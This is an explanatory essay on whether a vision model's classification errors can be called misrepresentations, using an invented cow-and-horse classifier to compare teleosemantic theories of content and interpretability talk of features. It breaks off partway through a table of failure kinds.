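# Describing the errors of trained vision models as misrepresentations

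## What does it mean to say that a vision model misrepresents an image?

A vision model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image as input and returns a label, a sentence or some other output about it. Philosophers, and some of the researchers who study the insides of neural networks, describe certain mistakes by these models as misrepresentations. For example, they might say that a state inside the network stood for a horse when the photograph showed a cow. This description implies not only that the output was wrong, but also that the network contains a state that is about the scene and can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, as a map can. How a physical thing comes to be about something else is an old problem in the philosophy of mind. It has recently become a practical problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural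 networks do by examining their internal computations.

### How an image classifier works

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) gives the example of a greyscale picture of a cat with 1,434 by 1,076 pixels, or about 1.5 million numbers, each with one of 256 possible values. This format works well for tasks such as computing the average brightness, but poorly for detecting whether the picture contains a cat, because the value of any single pixel is barely related to whether a cat is present.

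An image classifier changes the format in stages, or layers. Each unit (or neuron) in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that turns every negative number into zero. Torralba, Isola and Freeman, in *Neural Networks*, write a small network of this sort as

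$$z = W_1x + b_1, \qquad h = g(z), \qquad y = W_2h + b_2$$

Here $x$ holds the pixel values, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the constants, and $g$ is the nonlinear function. The vector $h$ holds the activations of the middle, or "hidden", layer, and $y$ holds one score per label. A last step converts the scores into probabilities. Real classifiers have many more layers, but they can still be small. A demonstration network from Stanford's computer vision course, CS231n, sorts small pictures into ten classes with 17 layers and about 7,000 parameters (the weights and constants together).

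To set a network's parameters, the training program runs labelled photographs through the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how far the scores are from the right labels), and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this until the outputs mostly match the labels. The labels constrain only the output, and nobody specifies what a unit in the middle should respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. Torralba and colleagues also distinguish activations, which change with every photograph, from parameters, which training builds up gradually from a whole dataset. A single mistake therefore occurs in the activations, while the tendency to make that mistake lies in the parameters.

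A vision-language model feeds the results of visual processing into a language model. *Semantic Consistency of Vision Tokens* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each (an image 224 pixels square with 14-pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 lists). A connector converts these lists into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the user's question. *LatentLens* (2026) explains that developers can train such a system on pairs of images and captions, with a loss that penalises poor predictions of the caption's words. The output is a sentence such as "a horse is standing by the gate", which is true or false in the ordinary sense, whereas a classifier gives only a label with a score. However, a simple classifier is a better example for asking whether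 a model's internal states can be false, because a false output sentence does not show whether any of the states that led to it were false.

### Three descriptions of one error

Take an invented network that sorts farm photographs into cows and horses. One unit in its last hidden layer, H, behaves as follows on 2,000 test photographs ("fires" means that its activation exceeds 0.5):

| Photographs | Number | H fires on | Rate |
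|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Cows in daylight | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Cows at dusk | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The network outputs "horse" whenever H fires and "cow" otherwise. One evening someone photographs a cow by a fence. H fires, so the network outputs "horse".

A statistical description places this error in a pattern. The network mislabels 89 of 1,000 cows, and 80 of those 89 are among the hundred photographed at dusk. The network is eighty times as likely to label a cow a horse at dusk as in daylight. From these figures the farmer can learn how often the error happens, under what conditions, and how far to trust the network tomorrow evening. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this kind of study behavioural, meaning that it works from pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set and treats the model as a black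 box.

A mechanistic description traces the activations that lead to the output. Suppose that H takes its input from two earlier units. B responds to the outline of a large four-legged body, and P responds to high-contrast patches like those on many cows' coats. The activation of H is 2B − 3P − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. A patched cow in daylight gives B = 0.9 and P = 0.8, so the sum is −1.1 and H is zero. At dusk the contrast fades, giving B = 0.8 and P = 0.1, so H = 0.8. The output layer computes a horse score of 2H, which is 1.6, against a fixed cow score of 1, so the model labels the image "horse".

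This explains how the photograph led to the label, and it shows where a repair would help, because a version of P that still worked in dim light would have kept H inactive. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count such guidance as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations in any science. The mechanism also groups together errors that the table separates, since a plain brown cow in full daylight would also leave P near zero. (The glosses on B and P are there for readability. A strict version would list only numbers.) But the arithmetic contains no mistake. The same activations would have produced the same label if the animal had been a horse, and then nobody would call the label an error.

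On the content description, the network represented the cow as a horse. H's firing has the content "there is a horse here", but there was no horse, and the output layer responded as would have been right if there had been one. This description identifies what the network got wrong and why it made that particular mistake. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give a parallel example in *Use and usability*, in which a human or robot hand closes on thin air. A reasonable guess is that some internal state had the effects it would have had if an object had been there. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the idea to a neural network that closely but imperfectly follows a simple algorithm. Where the network and the algorithm differ, it is natural to describe the network as misrepresenting two different inputs as the same, and perhaps this misrepresentation helps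 explain the wrong label.

All three descriptions could apply to the same image of a cow at dusk. The dispute is over whether the content description helps explain the error. Someone who already has the error rates and the weights may suspect that it only restates them in more familiar words.

### The thin and the full sense of "representation"

The question is hard partly because machine-learning researchers call nearly everything inside a network a representation. Torralba and colleagues use the word for activations in general. The course notes in MIT's *Representation Learning* define a representation as a mapping from raw data to a more compact, structured form. In this thin sense, H is a representation, and so is every other unit in its layer, whatever it responds to. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend the usage as productive for engineering, but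 *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the word now covers too much to pick out an especially useful theoretical kind. A representation in the thin sense may lose information or be hard to decode, but it cannot be false.

Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels, which makes it fairly clear where misrepresentation becomes possible. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, which means only that the state depends statistically on it. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image may reach to the left for an object on the right. It seems obvious that this person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet its states carry as much information about the object's position as they would without the glasses, so they do not misrepresent it at Level 1. Similarly, H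 carries information about horses, but also about the wider class of horses and cows at dusk, and Level 1 gives no reason to count the cows at dusk as errors.

To meet Level 2, a state must carry information that is useful for the system's goals or is in a format that later stages could plausibly use (researchers often test whether a simple linear formula can extract it). Errors become possible at this level because the information is judged against a goal. Baker and colleagues imagine that the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds to face-like objects such as electrical outlets exactly as it does to faces. Its response correctly represents "face or outlet" as a carrier of information, but misrepresents the outlet as a face relative to the task of identifying other people. H misrepresents the dusk cow in the same way relative to the task of sorting cows from horses. The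 weakness of Level 2 is that the researcher supplies the task. Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 cannot settle a disagreement about which task matters, and that a state could meet its requirements without affecting anything.

At Level 3, the system must use the state, meaning that the state must causally affect later processing or behaviour. A misrepresentation is then the particular state that caused a particular failure. In the invented network, the weight of 2 from H to the horse score provides the causal link. In a real network, researchers would have to establish this link by experiment, and causal influence alone would still not determine what the state represents.

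Baker and colleagues hold that each level suits different research, and they do not treat the higher levels as better. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, they informally polled visitors to their poster about the level at which they thought about representation and the level at which they published. Some people published at a lower level than they thought at, and nobody did the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the result suggests some caution about claims such as "this layer represents X", because the writer may have Level 3 in mind while relying on Level 1 or Level 2 evidence.

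To say that a model misrepresents an image requires at least Level 2. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and defines a representation as an activation pattern that carries information, is useful to the network, and can misrepresent: "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." The content description of the dusk cow depends on this full sense of "representation."

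### Vehicle, content and target

Philosophers distinguish several things that the word "representation" can refer to, including a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content, here H's activation of 0.8. The content is what that state represents as being so, here that there is a horse in the scene. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends the distinction to interpretability researchers and compares it to the difference between the lines on a map and the territory. A map can be wrong about the territory even though nothing is wrong with its ink. Likewise, when H activates at 0.8 and there is no horse, the error is in the content, because an activation can't itself be false.

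A content of this kind has a correctness condition, which is what must be true of the scene for the state to be accurate. For H, the scene must contain a horse. A mere association with horses would not be enough to give H such a condition. The sentence "there is a horse here" is either true or false, but the word "horse" on its own is neither. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, point out that generic talk of what networks encode tends to blur this distinction between representing a property and representing a whole fact. To describe H's firing as having such a content is to make the substantive assumption that it works like the sentence and not like the word.

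The target is whatever the network uses the state to represent on a given occasion, here the animal in this photograph. Without a target, there would be no error. If H's firing concerned only horses, the dusk photograph would have produced a representation of some absent horse, and the cow would not have been misrepresented. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, makes the related point that when a scientific model misrepresents, it still represents something, but badly. The claim is that H's activation (the vehicle) represents the animal in the photograph (the target) as a horse (the content), when the animal is a cow.

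### Where "feature" fits in

Interpretability papers mostly speak of "features", and they use the word both for the vehicle of a representation (the part of the network that represents) and for its content (what that part represents). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1, says that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", so these features are parts of the network. It later discusses a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and denies that the neuron responds to "some subtle shared feature" of these things, where "feature" means something in the pictures.

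In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) shift the meaning of "feature" in the opposite direction. They start with properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout. They admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and provisionally define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. But their example of such a property is curve detectors, which are parts of networks.

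The word "feature" still has no settled meaning. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it for a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes, and calls the direction that encodes the pattern a "feature vector". Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and circuit components, all internal to the model, as things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

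Using "feature" for both a vehicle and its content does little harm for many purposes, but it causes confusion when describing errors. Suppose someone says that "the horse feature was present when the network processed the cow". If "feature" means the vehicle, the sentence is true and means that the activation was high. If it means the content, the sentence is false, because the cow did not have the property of being a horse. The network misrepresents the cow because the vehicle is present without the property it represents, and this is hard to state when one word covers both.

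Olah and colleagues remark on a related problem, that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates highly with the object. Both descriptions could fit the same neuron with the same record of firing, but they assign it different contents, so which firings count as errors depends on the description. The same difficulty arises for H, which in the arithmetic above responds to large bodies without visible patches. If that is also its content, then H was accurate about the dusk cow, whose patches really were hard to see, and the fault lies with an output layer that treats such bodies as horses.

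Researchers differ on whether there is a fact of the matter here. Poldrack argues that the states of trained networks are legitimate representations in the philosophical sense, since they contribute to the networks' success. Baker and colleagues think that asking whether a state is "really" a representation matters much less once several notions of representation are under consideration, but they still ask the narrower question of whether the system really has the structure that a given theory attributes to it.

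Saying of H that "the network represented the cow as a horse" is more than a manner of speaking only if three conditions hold. First, something must make "horse" the content of H, rather than "horse or cow at dusk". Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. Second, there must be a way to find out whether later layers use H as a representation of a horse, with probes that read information off the activations or with interventions that change them. Third, the description must tell people who already have the error rates and the weights something they did not know.

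## What makes an internal state false rather than true of something else?

H fires on nearly all horses and on most cows at dusk, so it might mean "there is a horse or a cow at dusk here" rather than "there is a horse here". In that case H was accurate about the cow by the fence, and the network contained no false state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the broader reading.

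The problem is most obvious for the simplest theory of content, on which a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who glimpses a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms when she sees a cat. Intuitively, her belief is false, but because a fox caused it, on this theory it means "a cat or a small fox" and is true. Any other apparent error would also count as true, because its cause would be part of what the state means.

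### Why correlation does not pick out "horse"

It is tempting to reply that horses make H fire far more often than dusk cows do, so "horse" should be the best statistical fit. The 2,000 test photographs show otherwise. Count H as right if it fires when the reading is true of the scene, or stays silent when the reading is false:

| Reading of H | Right when firing | Right when silent | Right overall | Chance that the reading is true, given that H fires |
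|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 950 | 911 | 1,861 (93.05%) | 91.4% |
| "Horse or cow at dusk" | 1,030 | 891 | 1,921 (96.05%) | 99.1% |
| "Whatever makes H fire" | 1,039 | 961 | 2,000 (100%) | 100% |

If H means "horse", it makes 139 errors, because it misses 50 horses and fires on 89 cows. If it means "horse or cow at dusk", 80 of the firings on cows become correct, but the 20 dusk cows on which it did not fire become errors, so the total is 79. The disjunction also fits H better by mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It scores 0.77 bits, compared with 0.64 for "horse".

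Whatever the numbers, anyone can improve the fit of a reading by adding to it the cases in which it fails, until, as in the last row of the table, H is never wrong. So a measure that rewards fit can't also identify the errors. Landau and Keren make this point against the claim that large models are converging on a single representation of reality. The evidence for convergence compares how different models arrange the same inputs by similarity, which doesn't determine what any state represents or which of its occurrences are errors. They also cite a 2026 proof that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a given property grows as models get larger.

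*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, describes how misrepresentation can mislead interpretability researchers. Wentworth imagines an image-generating network with an activation vector for horses. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network wrongly activates the vector and cleans up the picture as if it showed a horse. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are involved would miss this one. A researcher who did find it might think it was polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things, when it had one meaning and was sometimes false. Correlations between activations and inputs do not distinguish these two cases.

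One possible fix is to count only what causes H to fire in good conditions. This would exclude cows at dusk, because the light is poor. But H also fires on nine cows in daylight. And if "good conditions" just means conditions in which only horses make H fire, the definition assumes the content it is meant to define.

Petersen proposes taking the missing standard from functions, which is the basic idea of teleosemantics. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it stops, because animals still have hearts as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Hearts also thump, but the noise doesn't explain why animals still have them, so thumping is not a function of the heart. If H has the function of firing for horses, then it fails at that function when it fires for a cow. For interpretability, this means asking what training optimised a vector to do, as well as what the vector does. Wentworth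 doubts that this is the right solution, but thinks it at least addresses error, which purely correlational methods do not.

### Perfect and imperfect indicators

Fred Dretske's version of the idea starts from indication. In his strict sense, a state N indicates a condition F only if F holds and the probability of F given N is 1, with certain background conditions fixed. Indication can't be false, since a state that occurs without F does not indicate F. Dretske therefore held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. The function comes from learning. Trial and error makes a state control some behaviour because the state indicates something useful, and what it indicates becomes its content.

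Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this theory faces a dilemma. Suppose that the correlation during learning must be perfect. Then content is fairly determinate, but there can be no errors during learning, only in some later environment. Real learners make mistakes from the start, and Buckner adds that they go on improving for decades, so there is no clean break between learning and use. (A classifier is unusual here, because its training does have a last step.)

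Requiring strict indication gives the wrong answer for H anyway. If the training photographs resembled the test set, the probability of a horse given that H fires was about 0.91, so H never strictly indicated horses. It didn't strictly indicate "horse or cow at dusk" either. It did perfectly track, roughly, a large body without visible patches, and on that reading it was accurate about the dusk cow.

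If imperfect correlation is enough for representation, errors in training become possible, but H correlated to some degree with many things, such as horses, animals with plain coats, large bodies without visible patches, and photographs with the label "horse". Buckner gives the example of a bird's internal state that correlates to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement depends only on how well each of these correlates with reward, and each does to some degree, so the learning history does not determine which one the state represents.

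Dretske recognised a form of this problem in certain marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them upwards, which kills them. This looks like natural misrepresentation, but if the magnets' function was only ever to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly. In 1986, Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be the content. Once training has ended, H responds to one fixed combination of cues, so on this version of the theory it has no determinate content.

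### What later layers need and what earlier layers respond to

On Ruth Millikan's approach, the content of a state depends on what the systems that use it need. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives a version that fits H well. A downstream system, whose purpose is to achieve an end E, responds to a representation R with behaviour B. The content of R is the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. For H, R is its firing, B is the addition of 2H to the horse score, E is the right label, and C is the presence of a horse. Raising the horse score does not lead to the right label when the animal is a cow at dusk. The content of H is therefore "horse" rather than "horse or cow at dusk", so H was false of the cow by the fence.

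This approach also explains why the error rate doesn't matter. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and an eagle call makes the others look up. Papineau supposes that the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes trigger most of their eagle calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up only helps when there is an eagle, and a wasted glance costs much less than a missed eagle. Similarly, H could fire on more cows than horses and still mean "horse". (The literature on reliable misrepresentation considers the extreme case, a state that is false in the same way every time.)

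The main objection is that a theory based on users' needs makes contents too specific. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and on Millikan's theory the state that triggers the snap means "frog food". But an infected fly would not have helped the frog's ancestors, so perhaps the state means "uninfected frog food". In Karen Neander's example, a male hoverfly chases a female, and his state would seem to mean "a fertile female who will survive long enough to lay eggs". A similar problem arises for H. Raising the horse score lowered the loss in training only when the photograph had the label "horse", so perhaps H means "a horse that the labeller has not mislabelled".

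Millikan replies that the earlier stages that produce the state must be sensitive to whatever the state represents. This would stop the state from representing the labeller's mistakes, which leave no trace in the photograph. But B and P take much the same values for a horse as for a cow at dusk, so if H can represent only what they respond to, its content may be less specific than "horse".

On Neander's own theory, a perceptual state represents what the mechanisms that produce it were selected for responding to. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that those mechanisms actually had. The nutritional value of a fly has no effect on a frog's eye, so the frog's state means "something small, dark and moving".

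An imaginary case from the philosopher Paul Pietroski shows how far Millikan's and Neander's theories can diverge. A mutation gives some colour-blind animals, the kimu, a brain state that red things cause and that the animals enjoy. They climb a hill every morning to look at something red, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley below. On Millikan's theory the brain state means that there are no snorf here, and on Neander's it means that something is red. Pietroski points out that the kimu would happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf, which suggests that Neander's reading predicts their behaviour better, but Millikan accepts the snorf reading.

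On Neander's theory, H would mean something like "a large four-legged animal with a plain coat", because the earlier units respond to outline and contrast, not to species. H would be about the coat rather than the contrast in the image because Neander adds that when a system responds to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, the more distant cause is the content. The dusk cow has a patched coat, so H was false of it. But H represented the cow as having a plain coat, not as a horse, so it would have been accurate about a brown cow with no patches.

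Neander's critics doubt that the rule stops content from shifting to ever nearer causes. The worry seems particularly serious for an image classifier, whose entire input is a grid of pixels. If the content of H is just a pattern of pixel values, H is never wrong. It is also unclear whether Neander's motive for modest contents applies to trained networks. A frog that snaps at a pellet is working as designed, and Neander finds it odd to say it has made an error. But Neander accepts that people, whose abilities come from learning and inference, often misrepresent without malfunctioning, and H is also a product of learning.

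Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains that contents close to the perceptible cues maximise the chance that a state is true when it occurs, while contents close to what the system needs maximise the value of the state when it is true. The last column of the table above measures the chance of being true, so the worse result for "horse" is expected.

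Bergman argues that some simple states have indeterminate content, much as it is indeterminate exactly where "bald" stops applying. This would explain why theorists can't agree on which content a theory should assign to the frog's state. Bergman thinks human beliefs escape the problem because they take part in inference. H feeds a single score, so it is more like the frog's state. If Bergman is right, there may be no fact about whether H misrepresented the dusk cow as a horse, even though there is a fact about whether the output label was wrong.

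### Task functions

Nicholas Shea's theory fits trained networks better than the older theories do, because it does not depend on evolution. Shea argues that, in many central cases, the outputs that count as successes that correct representation could explain are the system's task functions. A task function is an outcome that some process has stabilised and that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. The stabilising process can be natural selection, a contribution to the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. Shea also allows a designer's intentions to play this role.

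The invented classifier easily meets these conditions. It outputs "horse" for grey horses and brown ones, grazing or galloping, and training stabilised this outcome by adjusting the weights whenever the scores differed from the labels. Shea then asks which relation between H and the world the network exploits to produce the right labels. Suppose that the training set included correctly labelled cows at dusk. The loss went down when H fired on a horse but went up when it fired on one of these cows, and the next update then adjusted the weights to reduce that response. H's correlation with horses therefore explains why H kept its positive weight to the horse score, so H means "horse" and was false when it fired on the cow by the fence.

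But suppose that the training set contained no cows at dusk. One commenter on the Wentworth and Petersen dialogue raises this problem for an evolved horse detector. If no ancestor ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against firing at one, so it is hard to see why such a firing counts as a malfunction. A teleosemanticist can answer that cows at dusk never contributed to success either, so they are not part of the content. This seems right, and it rules out "horse or cow at dusk", the kind of disjunction that gives the problem its name. A harder rival for H is a simple description of how things look, such as "large body without visible patches", which could have been true of every horse that helped to lower the loss and false of every cow in the training set.

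Another commenter doubts that training optimises single components to represent a single category such as horses. A network could recognise objects with units for "horse or night cow or submarine or a back leg of a tarantula", provided that it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Training adjusts each weight for its effect on the total loss, given all the other weights. In the invented network, the output layer receives input only from H, so H's content comes almost directly from the task of the whole network. In a real network, with thousands of units in a layer, the content "horse" may belong to a pattern across many units rather than to any single one. Some critics, such as Frances Egan, who treats content as an explanatory gloss on the mechanism, also question how much such contents explain.

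### Which standard applies to a trained network?

These theories assume that the network has a job. At least four things could define the job of a trained classifier: the labels in its training set, the loss, the designer's aim, and the purpose of whoever uses it. They usually define the same job, so the choice between them is easy to overlook.

Suppose that the designer's aim, the training labels and the buyer's use don't agree. The designer wants a network that sorts horses from cows, and hires a contractor to label the training photographs. The contractor works too fast and labels nine in ten of the cows photographed at dusk as horses. After training on these labels, H fires on all cows at dusk. A farmer then buys the network to control a barn door, which should open for horses at any hour and for cows only at dusk. Consider two training photographs of cows at dusk, one labelled "horse"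 and the other "cow". Is H's firing accurate for either cow?

| Standard | Dusk cow with the label "horse" | Dusk cow with the label "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own label | Accurate | False |
| The response that minimises total loss | Accurate | Accurate |
| The designer's aim | False | False |
| The farmer's purpose | Accurate | Accurate |

The labels and the loss give different results for the second cow because the loss is summed over the whole dataset. With the usual classifier loss, each photograph contributes −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to its label. Suppose for simplicity that all cows at dusk produce the same activations, so the network must assign them all the same probabilities. If it assigns 90% to "horse", the average loss on these photographs is 0.33. If it assigns 10%, which is closer to the truth about the animals, the average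 is 2.08. Training therefore pushes H towards firing on every cow at dusk, including the one in ten that the contractor labelled correctly.

Language models are a real case of the same divergence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, stabilises probable continuations. Nothing in that process selects against a probable continuation for being false. Fine-tuning on feedback about the quality of answers does tend to select against false or incoherent answers because they are false or incoherent. On a theory that defines a model's task by its history of stabilisation, models trained in these two ways are doing different tasks, so the same output could be a success for one and an error for the other.

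One drawback of relying on the farmer's purpose is that it can change overnight. If the farmer decides to leave the cows out at dusk, H's firings on them become errors, although nothing about the network or its history has changed. Baker and colleagues accept such shifts. People use positions on a line to represent dates, and engineers retrain networks for new tasks, and they regard these cases as new roles for old representations, not necessarily as misuse. Petersen is stricter. For Petersen, an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat misrepresents it only because people have a background standard that it should pick out real cats, just as a false sentence in Wikipedia is false only through its readers. The philosophers wanted to find states that are wrong by the system's own standards, which neither the farmer's purpose nor the designer's aim can supply.

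The designer's aim is useful for finding faults in a classifier, though, because it is the only standard in the table by which H is wrong about both cows, and so the only one by which the contractor's mistakes caused a fault in the network. However, nobody can determine this standard from the weights. Shea's theory does not settle which standard to use, since it recognises both functions that come from learning and functions that come from design, and here the two give opposite answers. A claim that the network represented the cow as a horse is therefore incomplete without the standard it relies on.

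### Content as what learning is heading towards

Buckner tries to find a standard inside the system by looking at its future instead of its past. The theory applies to systems that predict their own sensory input and revise themselves when a prediction fails. For example, an animal that classifies a plastic decoy as a duck expects quacking and feathers, based on earlier experience, but finds neither. It then changes how much weight it gives to different cues, perhaps relying more on quacking, without an outside teacher telling it that there was no duck.

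On Buckner's definition, the content of a state N that currently responds to a set of cues F is the property F+ that N would probably come to track better through further correction, given the environment. A three-year-old who calls a tiger at the zoo a "big kitty" can therefore have a representation of cats, not of cats-or-tigers, even though she has never been able to tell cats from tigers, because correcting her mistakes is likely to make her better at tracking cats.

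The theory usefully suggests experiments. Researchers had argued for two decades about whether animals such as chimpanzees and ravens represent what others can *see* or only the direction of their gaze. Buckner and two colleagues trained ravens to look through a peephole to steal food that an experimenter had hidden. The ravens then hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded their food as they did when a rival was watching them, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner takes this to show that the ravens had represented seeing all along, since they could apply the same representation to a new cue, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

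An ordinary classifier does not qualify for such content even while it is still learning. Its errors come from labels that people supply, and Buckner excludes supervised learning because the programmer or "oracle" then does "the very semantic work that needs explaining". The exclusion makes sense because Buckner aims to explain how a system could have content of its own, but it means that the theory does not apply directly to H or to any other state in a network that has learned only from labels.

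Developers usually freeze a network's weights before releasing it, which raises the question of whether its states can still have content, even if the network learned by predicting its own input. Buckner does not discuss frozen weights. His definition of content ends with the condition "if it is revised at all", which might suggest that a frozen state keeps its content so long as further learning *would* improve it in the right direction. But his treatment of frogs suggests that a frozen state would lack content. Fodor had remarked that frogs will go on snapping at pellets forever, whereas people who swat at a mere appearance of a fly can recover from the mistake. Buckner concludes that frogs which cannot revise their responses have no forward-looking content.

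Like the frog, a frozen network will keep making the same mistake whatever happens next, labeling the same cow a horse every evening at dusk. In a note, Buckner adds that systems that by their constitution cannot improve should not be assigned content that goes beyond what their best discriminations support. For H, that content would be "large body without visible patches", which was true of the cow at dusk.

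Oddly, this means that if two identical copies of a self-correcting network process the same photograph with the same activations, but one is frozen and the other is still learning, only the one still learning can misrepresent the cow as a horse. Developers can unfreeze the other copy and train it further, so perhaps it is not inherently incapable of misrepresenting. But then its content depends on what they would train it on. Training on the contractor's labels would move H towards "horse or cow at dusk".

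### Networks without a history

Theories that rely on the past have the odd consequence that two physically identical systems can differ in whether they represent anything. Donald Davidson imagined a freak accident in a swamp that creates an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. On standard teleosemantic theories, Swampman's states have no functions and therefore no content, although nobody who met him would notice a difference. Similarly, a network's random starting weights could happen to match the trained classifier's exactly. That network would output "horse" for the same cow, but on these theories its H would not be false, because it would not represent anything.

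Some teleosemanticists, including Millikan and Neander, accept this result and think the contrary intuition is mistaken, much as someone before modern chemistry might have wrongly thought water could exist without H₂O. Others define functions without reference to history, for example by what a trait would contribute to an organism's fitness. Landau and Keren favour Shea's response, on which a Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as feedback from the world stabilises some of his behaviour. The accidental network would acquire content in this way if someone trained it further. It might acquire content sooner if a designer adopted it as a horse detector, since Shea accepts functions that come from design.

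Williams and colleagues mention a family of theories on which content comes from a correspondence between the structure of internal states and the structure of what they represent. On such a theory, a network's wiring might fix its contents without any history. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments related to this idea. The experimenters scramble the neurons of a network that classifies handwritten digits, then test whether the relations among the neurons are enough to recover which digit each output neuron represents. Success would show that the wiring carries this information. But checking an answer still means comparing it with the digit that the neuron learned to report, so the training labels are still the standard for correctness.

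### Is a mistake just a bad prediction?

A commenter on the Wentworth and Petersen dialogue rejects the appeal to functions and proposes a test based on predictions. On this test, a horse state that responds to a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the state may accurately be said to mean "either horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was wrong in an objective, physical sense. The commenter also wants perceptions to count as right or wrong even when they don't affect anyone's evolutionary fitness, as when someone sees a comet as a star. Wentworth is sympathetic, and says that a similar comment, which holds that beliefs are ultimately about future observations,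 is much closer to his own view than Petersen's is.

This test is attractive because it doesn't depend on history, so it would apply to frozen networks and Swampmen. But the invented classifier makes hardly any predictions. It predicts nothing about flashlights, and H's only direct effect is to raise the horse score, while the cow score stays fixed. That evening the scores were 1.6 for "horse" and 1 for "cow", which softmax converts to a 65% probability of a horse. If 65% of the scenes that produce these scores do contain horses, this was a reasonable estimate for an ambiguous photograph, and it is unclear that the network made a bad prediction, though a single confident wrong label would be easier to fault.

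There is also a risk of circularity, because the expectation that the light will reveal *a horse* is itself a representation, and something has to make its content "a horse" rather than "a horse or a cow that looks like one". The regress can stop if the predictions are about the input itself. A network that predicts the next frame of a video, with the floodlight on, produces pixel values that anyone can compare with the pixels that arrive. Buckner's theory also relies on predictions of this kind, since the animal with the decoy detects its error from the missing quacks and feathers, not from the absence of a duck as such. Wentworth's image-generating network is closer to this case than H is, because its horse vector affects the picture it produces. If the picture shows a horse's head where the original photograph has horns, the mismatch counts against "horse or cow at night" as the meaning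 of the vector.

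## What kinds of representational failure can a vision model have?

Even if H has a definite meaning, "the network misrepresented the cow" could describe several failures that need different repairs. If H means "horse" and fires on a cow in fog, a better camera might help. If H means "plain coat", a better camera wouldn't help, and the farmer should instead add photographs of brown cows to the training set.

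The table below divides a vision model's representational failures into six kinds. The classification is this report's own synthesis, but the idea of a forced error comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins.

| Failure | Definition | Example from the farm | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False state | A state has the right content for the task but occurs when that content is false | H means "horse" and fires on a cow in fog | A clearer view of the same animal turns the state off |
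| Stand-in property | A state represents some other property, perhaps correctly, and later layers use it as if it represented the label | H means "plain coat" and fires on a brown cow | The state stays on in a clear view, and follows the other property when that property and the label come apart |
| Forced error | No state available to the network could represent the target correctly | A donkey walks past a network that has states only for horses and cows | Clearer views do not help, and no pattern of activations separates donkeys from the other animals |
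| Wrong grain | The content is broader or narrower than the task requires | A unit means "hoofed animal", which is true of horses and cows alike | The state ignores differences that matter to the label, or changes with differences that do not |
| Binding error | The network represents each property correctly but joins one to the wrong object | A brown horse stands beside a white cow, and the network represents a white horse | The error disappears when one of the animals leaves the picture |
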